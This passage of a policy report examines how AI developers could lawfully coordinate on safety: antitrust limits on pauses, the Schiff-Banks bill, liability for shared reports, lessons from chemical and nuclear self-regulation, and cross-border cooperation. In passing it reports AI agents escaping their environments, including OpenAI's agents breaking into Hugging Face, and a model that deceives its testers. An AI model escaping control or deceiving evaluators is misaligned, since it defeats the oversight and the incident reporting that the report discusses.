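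| Mutual auditor | To pause when an auditor they all use reports a failure | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still serious |
| Legal requirement | To obey the law | None |

Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor to the first two versions and think it more feasible than a law. They suggest that separate contracts with an outside body would avoid the antitrust problem, but note that they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less sure, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The developers could argue that the tests were objective and the auditor independent, which might persuade a court to use the rule of reason.

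Developers will not trust one another to keep a private pause unless it has firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Safety may not be a defence, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethical code barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided that competition is good for customers.

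Developers could argue that their case is different because the engineers wanted to stop competition on price altogether, whereas a pause triggered by a failed test would be temporary and would concern a particular danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether a court agreed.

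### The staff petition and the September lawsuit

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so management as well as staff had a part in the petition.

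Antitrust law gives developers a further reason to ask the government to require a pause. Developers that obey such a law have not conspired with one another. They can also lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly lobbying the government.

The chief executives were less careful in September. Amodei wrote in his essay calling for slower development that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly supported him the same day, and Altman later said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

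On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that sells the chatbot Grok. They argued that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

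The complaint relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The plaintiffs still have to show that the four companies agreed to do something, and statements by several executives that slower progress would be wise are weak evidence of an agreement. But a lawyer who reads the complaint will probably advise executives to stop discussing a slowdown in public, which would leave outsiders knowing less.

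Encouragement from the White House would not protect them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which had argued that federal officials knew about their scheme to raise prices and went along with it. The ruling is relevant to SAFA because its founders began planning it after the White House reportedly told them to agree on standards among themselves.

A supervised industry body would have a stronger defense against antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions because Congress had put those rates under the control of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body could make a similar argument if its rules needed a government agency's approval, which the limits on private delegation require anyway. Congress could also grant antitrust immunity expressly.

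### Guidance and the protections that already exist

Agency guidance is the quickest remedy, because agencies can issue it without Congress. From 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements they would normally leave alone. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. The leading AI developers probably would not have qualified for either.

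The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and, on 23 February 2026, opened an inquiry into replacing them, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies could use new guidance to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but the guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

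A developer can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" saying whether the department expects to challenge it. This would suit SAFA, which has months to settle its rules, but would be too slow for engineers who have just found a dangerous flaw.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research firmer protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time owe only actual damages if they lose. In the earlier example, the award would fall from $720 million to $240 million. The law covers research and testing under a contract, so it would suit a planned series of joint evaluations better than an urgent call between two engineers. It excludes agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of a product, so it would not protect an agreement to pause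 and might not protect a binding release standard.

The same law has a separate rule that protects standards bodies, but only if they are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. Three developers writing rules for an industry that includes Meta and many smaller companies would have trouble meeting those conditions. Even if they did, the rule would protect the standards body and not the companies that take part in it.

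Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act go further, because they give companies a defence against antitrust claims. Thomas suggested such an agreement as the first stage of his industry body. A federal agency must sponsor the agreement for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A president could use it for AI without a new statute, but would not have to.

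The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest precedent for sharing safety reports. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyberattack or ways to defend against one. That should cover a warning about stolen passwords, and perhaps some jailbreaks, but is unlikely to cover a finding that a model deceives its testers. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal, and that a House draft on AI would extend the law through the 2035 fiscal year.

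### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill modeled on the cybersecurity law, with companion legislation in the House. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill also covers biological and other weapons, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself dangerously.

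The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development and release of AI if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. An early draft of the idea, which Felstead quoted in 2025, exempted only exchanges of information and assistance.

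A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. It would also need internal controls to keep the information from being used for other purposes. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

These conditions would make the exemption hard to use as cover for ordinary price-fixing, but the rules on pauses are loose. Companies would have to give notice of a pause but would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length. The department would also have to keep the notices secret, so the leading developers could agree to hold back their best models without the public knowing. Requiring developers to disclose that a pause exists and how long it will last would reveal little to an attacker.

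The bill also leaves some doubt about distillation, although preventing it is one of the bill's main aims. The exemption for sharing information would let two developers warn each other about a suspicious customer, but it does not permit boycotts. If they agreed to cut the customer off, they would probably have to rely on the provision for limiting use and notify the department first.

In September, Gold (2026) reported that senators had sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

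### Whether shared reports can be used in lawsuits

An antitrust exemption protects companies from a claim that they should not have exchanged a report, but it does not stop someone else from using the report against them. A person harmed by an AI agent could demand relevant documents from the developer, a competitor that received its warning, or the consortium that passed the warning on. A judge can keep such documents from the public, but the plaintiff's lawyers will still read them.

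A developer that receives a warning is also exposed to liability. If it hears that a rival's agents escaped through a common software service, does nothing, and then its own agents escape the same way, the warning would be strong evidence that it knew about the danger. That is a good reason to act on warnings, but a cautious lawyer might prefer not to receive them. Lawyers already have reason to be wary, because California quoted OpenAI's own publications in its lawsuit.

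The Schiff-Banks bill has no general protection against this. It restricts how the government may use the notices about pauses, but it doesn't mention plaintiffs who sue over harm and seek the reports that companies send one another. The 2015 cybersecurity law is broader, as it shields companies from lawsuits over the act of sharing and limits regulators' use of what companies send to the government.

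Public access is a smaller problem. The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to demand files from a private consortium. But if a developer gives the same files to CAISI, a journalist can request them, although the government may withhold confidential commercial information. The bill would guarantee secrecy for notices about pauses but not for safety reports that developers send to CAISI. California's public records law exempts the incident reports that developers must file with the state.

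Congress faced a similar problem with hospitals, which were reluctant to analyse their mistakes in writing because patients could use what they wrote in court. A 2005 law lets hospitals send these analyses to approved safety organisations and, with a few exceptions, keeps them out of lawsuits. Patients can still obtain their medical records and sue over their injuries.

The same rule would work for AI. A developer could give a consortium its analysis of an escaped agent under legal protection, while the original logs remained available to courts and investigators. A federal statute would also protect the analysis from a state attorney general, which the aviation rule does not do, because a federal statute can bind state courts. The statute would need a clear limit on what counts as analysis, or companies would label embarrassing documents as safety work.

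### Whether the fear is exaggerated

Many people doubt that antitrust law is the real obstacle. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The FTC's chairman said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

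Antitrust lawyers tend to make a milder criticism. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, given the engineers' case.

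The best evidence that developers' fear of antitrust law is real comes from their handling of distillation. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's members had cautiously discussed how to identify it but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by people who had helped shape the Schiff-Banks bill, quotes him in support of the bill. The companies had a commercial reason to discuss countermeasures and apparently held back anyway, so their lawyers' concerns were probably sincere.

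The same explanation is much less convincing for other failures to cooperate. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks and other warnings since 2025, apparently without a legal challenge. No antitrust rule stops a developer from publishing its own incidents, giving an outside evaluator more time, or letting that evaluator publish without a veto, because it can do all of these things without making an agreement with a competitor.

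## Who joins, who stays out, and what happens across borders

A developer that can lawfully cooperate with its rivals may still prefer not to. Careless companies can stay outside a consortium, save the cost of testing and release their models sooner than members do. They can also join for the reputation and change nothing. Strict checks on members discourage this, but they also give careless companies more reason to stay out. Making entry easier brings in more companies, including some that do not intend to improve their safety practices.

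Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, uses economists' terms for these problems. Free riding is when a company stays out but benefits from other companies' efforts. Adverse selection is when bad performers join because they have the most to hide. Moral hazard is when a member makes less effort because nobody can see what it does.

### When joining pays

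Suppose a consortium charges each member $5 million a year, and its tests cost a member another $40 million in staff time, computing power and delayed releases. Membership reassures customers, which is worth $30 million a year to the company. The members' work also makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth $20 million a year to every developer, member or not. These figures are invented, but Nash points out in a discussion of trade associations' environmental codes that companies can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining.

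If nobody checks, a company gains $5 million a year by joining and running the tests, $20 million by staying out, and $45 million by paying the fee but skipping the tests.

Now suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a member that skips the tests, and being caught costs the company $120 million in fines and lost customers. Empty membership then has an expected loss of $15 million, but the company still does better by staying out than by joining and doing the work. To change that, membership has to offer a benefit that outsiders can't get. If the government bought AI only from members, and those contracts earned this company $25 million a year, joining and doing the work would become its best choice.

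| Yearly gain to the company, in $ million | No checks | Inspections | Inspections and contracts for members only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Join and do the work | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Join and skip the tests | 45 | −15 | 10 |

The result depends on the company's size. A small developer might gain only $5 million from reassured customers and $5 million from government contracts, but pay the same $45 million. It would lose $15 million a year by joining and doing the work, so it would stay out even if it cared about safety.

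### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The best-known evidence that companies can join a safety programme without changing their conduct comes from American chemical companies. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

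The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. A member had to work on reducing its waste, for instance, but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

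In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and product type would normally emit. A facility that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type. They then compared the programme's members, which numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, with the rest of the industry.

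Large companies, well-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to belong, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect. Companies that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to belong. Members' emissions then improved no faster than those of other companies, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly.

King and Lenox were cautious about that last result. It disappeared when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, and members may have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. They were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so without the comparison with non-members, a trade association could have wrongly credited its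 programme for the improvement.

The industry's representative replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005 every participant needed independent third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

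In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a statistical method designed to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They also found that the programme did not reduce pollution, and their results suggest it may have increased it. But in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme appeared to reduce accidents serious enough to kill someone or put three people in hospital. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe substantial disagreement among researchers about voluntary pollution programmes generally, with some finding them quite effective and others finding them useless or harmful.

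The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, an AI consortium with weak checks could be effective at helping members prevent theft of their models, which every developer wants anyway. It would do less about harm to outsiders that is hard to trace to a particular company.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it. King and Lenox could detect the problem in chemicals only because the government already required all factories, including those outside the programme, to report their emissions. AI has no comparable public record. To prove its worth, a consortium would have to persuade or pay some non-members to take the same tests as its members, unless a government required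 the tests.

### Nuclear start-ups and INPO

INPO, the US nuclear industry's peer-review body, has the inspections and outside pressure that Responsible Care lacked, but it is struggling to recruit new companies. Camacho reported in April 2026 that Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors to have joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

Another of the nine, Oklo, said it hoped to join as early as this year, and three more said membership was possible. An adviser to one of those three, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the government regulator had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. INPO developed its methods around large conventional plants, so the companies have reason to ask how well they fit the new reactors. Cost matters too. A former regulator told Camacho that a business will question anything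 that doesn't directly contribute to its profits, especially if it has never run a plant and so has not seen INPO improve a plant's reliability.

INPO has invited newcomers to join an advisory committee where they can influence how it works. Its supplier programme already had 11 members, including several companies with new designs, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. Many of the start-ups are years away from generating electricity. Insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so some of the start-ups' reluctance to join may disappear when they need insurance. AI developers don't yet face this pressure from insurers.

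### Why Meta and Nvidia resisted a new regulator

李 blamed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia for stalling the White House's draft order. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider, gives a milder account of Zuckerberg's role, in which he raised objections when Trump phoned him in the week of 17 August but did not ask him to drop the plan. Zuckerberg wanted anyone appointed to the body to share Trump's preference for light regulation.

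Meta's and Nvidia's interests differ from those of SAFA's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to all the leading developers and many smaller ones, so a rule that slows training or reduces the number of developers could cost it sales. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Microsoft helped to found the Frontier Model Forum, so the opponents of broad restrictions include a company that cooperates with other developers on safety.

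Zuckerberg then helped to shape the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. He began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before, according to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported. SAFA is supposed to do much of the same work, but the accord includes Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company. Companies that distrust a consortium designed by their rivals may be willing to join one they helped to design.

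The accord has the same weakness that King and Lenox found in the chemical codes. By 31 December each signatory is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. A company can complete all of these activities without making a model any safer. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

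### Small and open-weight developers

The critics who called SAFA a cartel fear that its founders will set a standard their rivals cannot afford. The $45 million in the earlier example would take 4.5% of a $1 billion annual AI research budget, the level at which Anthropic's proposed law would start to apply, but 45% of a start-up's $100 million budget. The founders could set such a standard without intending to exclude anyone, because engineers at a large company would naturally write down the procedures they already follow, which a company with 50 employees might be unable to copy.

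Open-weight developers have a further problem because they cannot control the copies of their models that other people hold. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer and repair a safeguard after release. A standard that required every developer to do these things would in practice prohibit open-weight models above the threshold, even if it never mentioned them. But anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, so a standard that ignored this would leave out some of the riskiest releases.

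The founders reply that their proposed thresholds would leave out companies whose models are well behind the frontier, so a small company with an ordinary chatbot would pay nothing. Thomas adds that for a company training a frontier model, taking part costs little compared with the computing power.

This is a good answer for companies far below the threshold, but less reassuring for a company about to cross it, which would suddenly have to meet standards written by its largest competitors. Computing power also tends to get cheaper, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers smaller companies over time. That is another reason to let a supervisor set the threshold, as Thomas proposes.

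His plan would include start-ups that train new frontier models, so that they can vote on the rules. For political reasons, each founding developer might at first need its own board seat, but the law would require elections once membership passed a set number, so that the founders had no permanent advantage. Fees could also depend on a company's size. The offshore oil industry's safety centre attracted smaller companies when it cut its fee to a nominal amount, although in AI the tests would probably cost much more than the fee.

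Under Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would have no vote and would answer directly to the supervisor, which could test these models at public expense and register those that pass. If a model failed, anyone could propose a repair and pay for another test. A company could deploy only a registered model, and would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

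Public testing would keep costs down, because a hundred companies could rely on one test. The declaration is harder to make honestly than it looks, because further training for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Criminals running their own copies at home would not sign it. The register would therefore mainly control what businesses use, under rules that the open-weight companies had no part in writing, which many of them already complain about.

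### Rules for foreign developers

A consortium competes most directly with an international agency when the developer is in another country. One approach is to make foreign companies obey the rules without letting them vote. Thomas would bar cloud companies, resellers and businesses from offering a foreign model in the United States unless the industry body had certified the American version. He notes that foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they did not write. He also argues that Chinese companies could not join in practice. Foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, he says, and Congress would never let a Chinese company try out the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

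This would give foreign developers a reason to meet American standards if they wanted American business customers. Thomas accepts that a determined individual would still get access. A larger gap is that the rule reaches only companies that sell their models in the United States. A Chinese developer that sold nothing there could still lose control of an agent that attacked American networks. Other countries could also copy the approach, and SAFA's founders would then have to obey Chinese or European rules they had no vote on.

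Under a reciprocal system, each country would test its own companies' models and accept the other countries' approvals. Thomas credits the idea to Google and considers it the lasting solution. Some scientists in China and the West also support it. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes a statement from a 2024 meeting in Venice whose participants included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the former president of the Chinese company Baidu. Under its proposals, developers would have to prove to their own national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. States would try to recognise one another's frameworks, and an international body would bring the national authorities together and eventually audit their rules.

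American officials could test American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones, so no foreign inspector would have to enter a laboratory and neither country would show its secrets to the other. But each would have to trust the other's tests. Aviation regulators rely heavily on one another's approvals, yet that trust quickly broke down after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. China grounded the aircraft two days before the American regulator did, and European officials later carried out their own review before letting it fly again. With AI, a country might also approve a weak test to help its own companies, and other governments would have trouble noticing. The international body in the Venice statement is meant to prevent this, so the system would still need something like an agency. An industry body could do the testing in one country, but other governments would probably want an official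 to vouch for the results.

The most ambitious consortium would be a worldwide body that included the companies themselves. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a single organisation of states, companies, researchers and civil society groups whose only aim would be to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. Its agreement would leave out human rights and other values on which governments disagree, and states could veto the basic standards. Bayer includes companies partly because they can agree on technical standards even when their governments are hostile to one another, citing the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards.

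Bayer proposes giving the organisation some power by controlling the interfaces that connect other software to advanced models. Companies would register these interfaces and sign a contract to follow the basic standards, and member states could suspend access for companies that broke it. This would work for models that people use through a company's servers, but it would do little about open-weight models running on users' own machines or models that a developer used only internally.

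Governments can also limit how far companies cooperate, as the IEEE's own history shows. In May 2019 the association barred employees of China's Huawei from reviewing papers for its journals because it feared breaking US export controls. It lifted the ban a few days later, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In AI, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Eight months later the US government added Zhipu to a list of companies that Americans need a licence to send controlled technology to. Zhipu could still publish a framework, but an American developer would need legal advice before sending Zhipu a detailed warning about a flaw. WANO's members cooperated across the Cold War divide, but their governments wanted them to.

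### What governments have agreed so far

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and in the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

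The incident channel is probably the most useful of these results because it could help even without inspection or a common standard. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a prompt explanation could stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But the channel belongs to the governments, which can pass on only what their companies have told them. A consortium could help by agreeing on what a company's incident report to its government should contain and how fast members must send it.

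On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but the document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The American absence is unsurprising after Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly. Google's absence is more awkward for SAFA, because Google is one of its three founders and has not made the promise about incident alerts that the other two have made.

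A gentler agreement, the Dumfries House Principles, followed in early December. Its ten commitments to responsible development grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted them, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Google and Nvidia signed both the principles and the White House accord, so neither rejects all safety commitments. Microsoft signed the principles and the Paris Call but not the accord, which had six signatories. With so many overlapping agreements, a company can choose the ones that suit it, and outsiders have to read several documents to learn what it has agreed to.

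### What a body without Chinese members could still do

A consortium without Chinese members could still do most of the work of addressing its own members' failures. A warning about a jailbreak is as useful to Anthropic whether or not a developer in Beijing receives it. An auditor can check whether OpenAI follows its policy without knowing what happens in China. These tasks make each member safer, so they don't depend on every developer taking part.

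A consortium could also learn something about Chinese models without anyone's permission, because several of China's leading developers publish their models' weights. It could download a new model, test what it can do with its safeguards removed, and warn businesses that plan to use it. Outsiders usually get less access than this to closed American models. But the tests would not reveal how the developer trained the model, what internal versions it has, or whether its staff ignored a warning.

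Chinese developers could in turn use whatever the consortium published. A method for stopping agents from escaping a test environment would help a Chinese company as much as an American one. Americans would also benefit if the Chinese company used it successfully, because an escaped agent might not stay in China. The consortium would have to separate such methods from findings that would also help a rival build a more powerful model. Anthropic's redactions of METR's November assessment suggest that companies will be cautious about what they share. An incident report with the technical details removed would be easier to send, and could go through the governments' channel.

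A joint slowdown is much harder without China, since SAFA's members could probably pause only while they expected to stay ahead. They would also have no way to find out whether the Chinese government was secretly training a model, or to convince it that the US government was not. Both tasks would require verification that the two governments accept, and so far they have announced only a dialogue.
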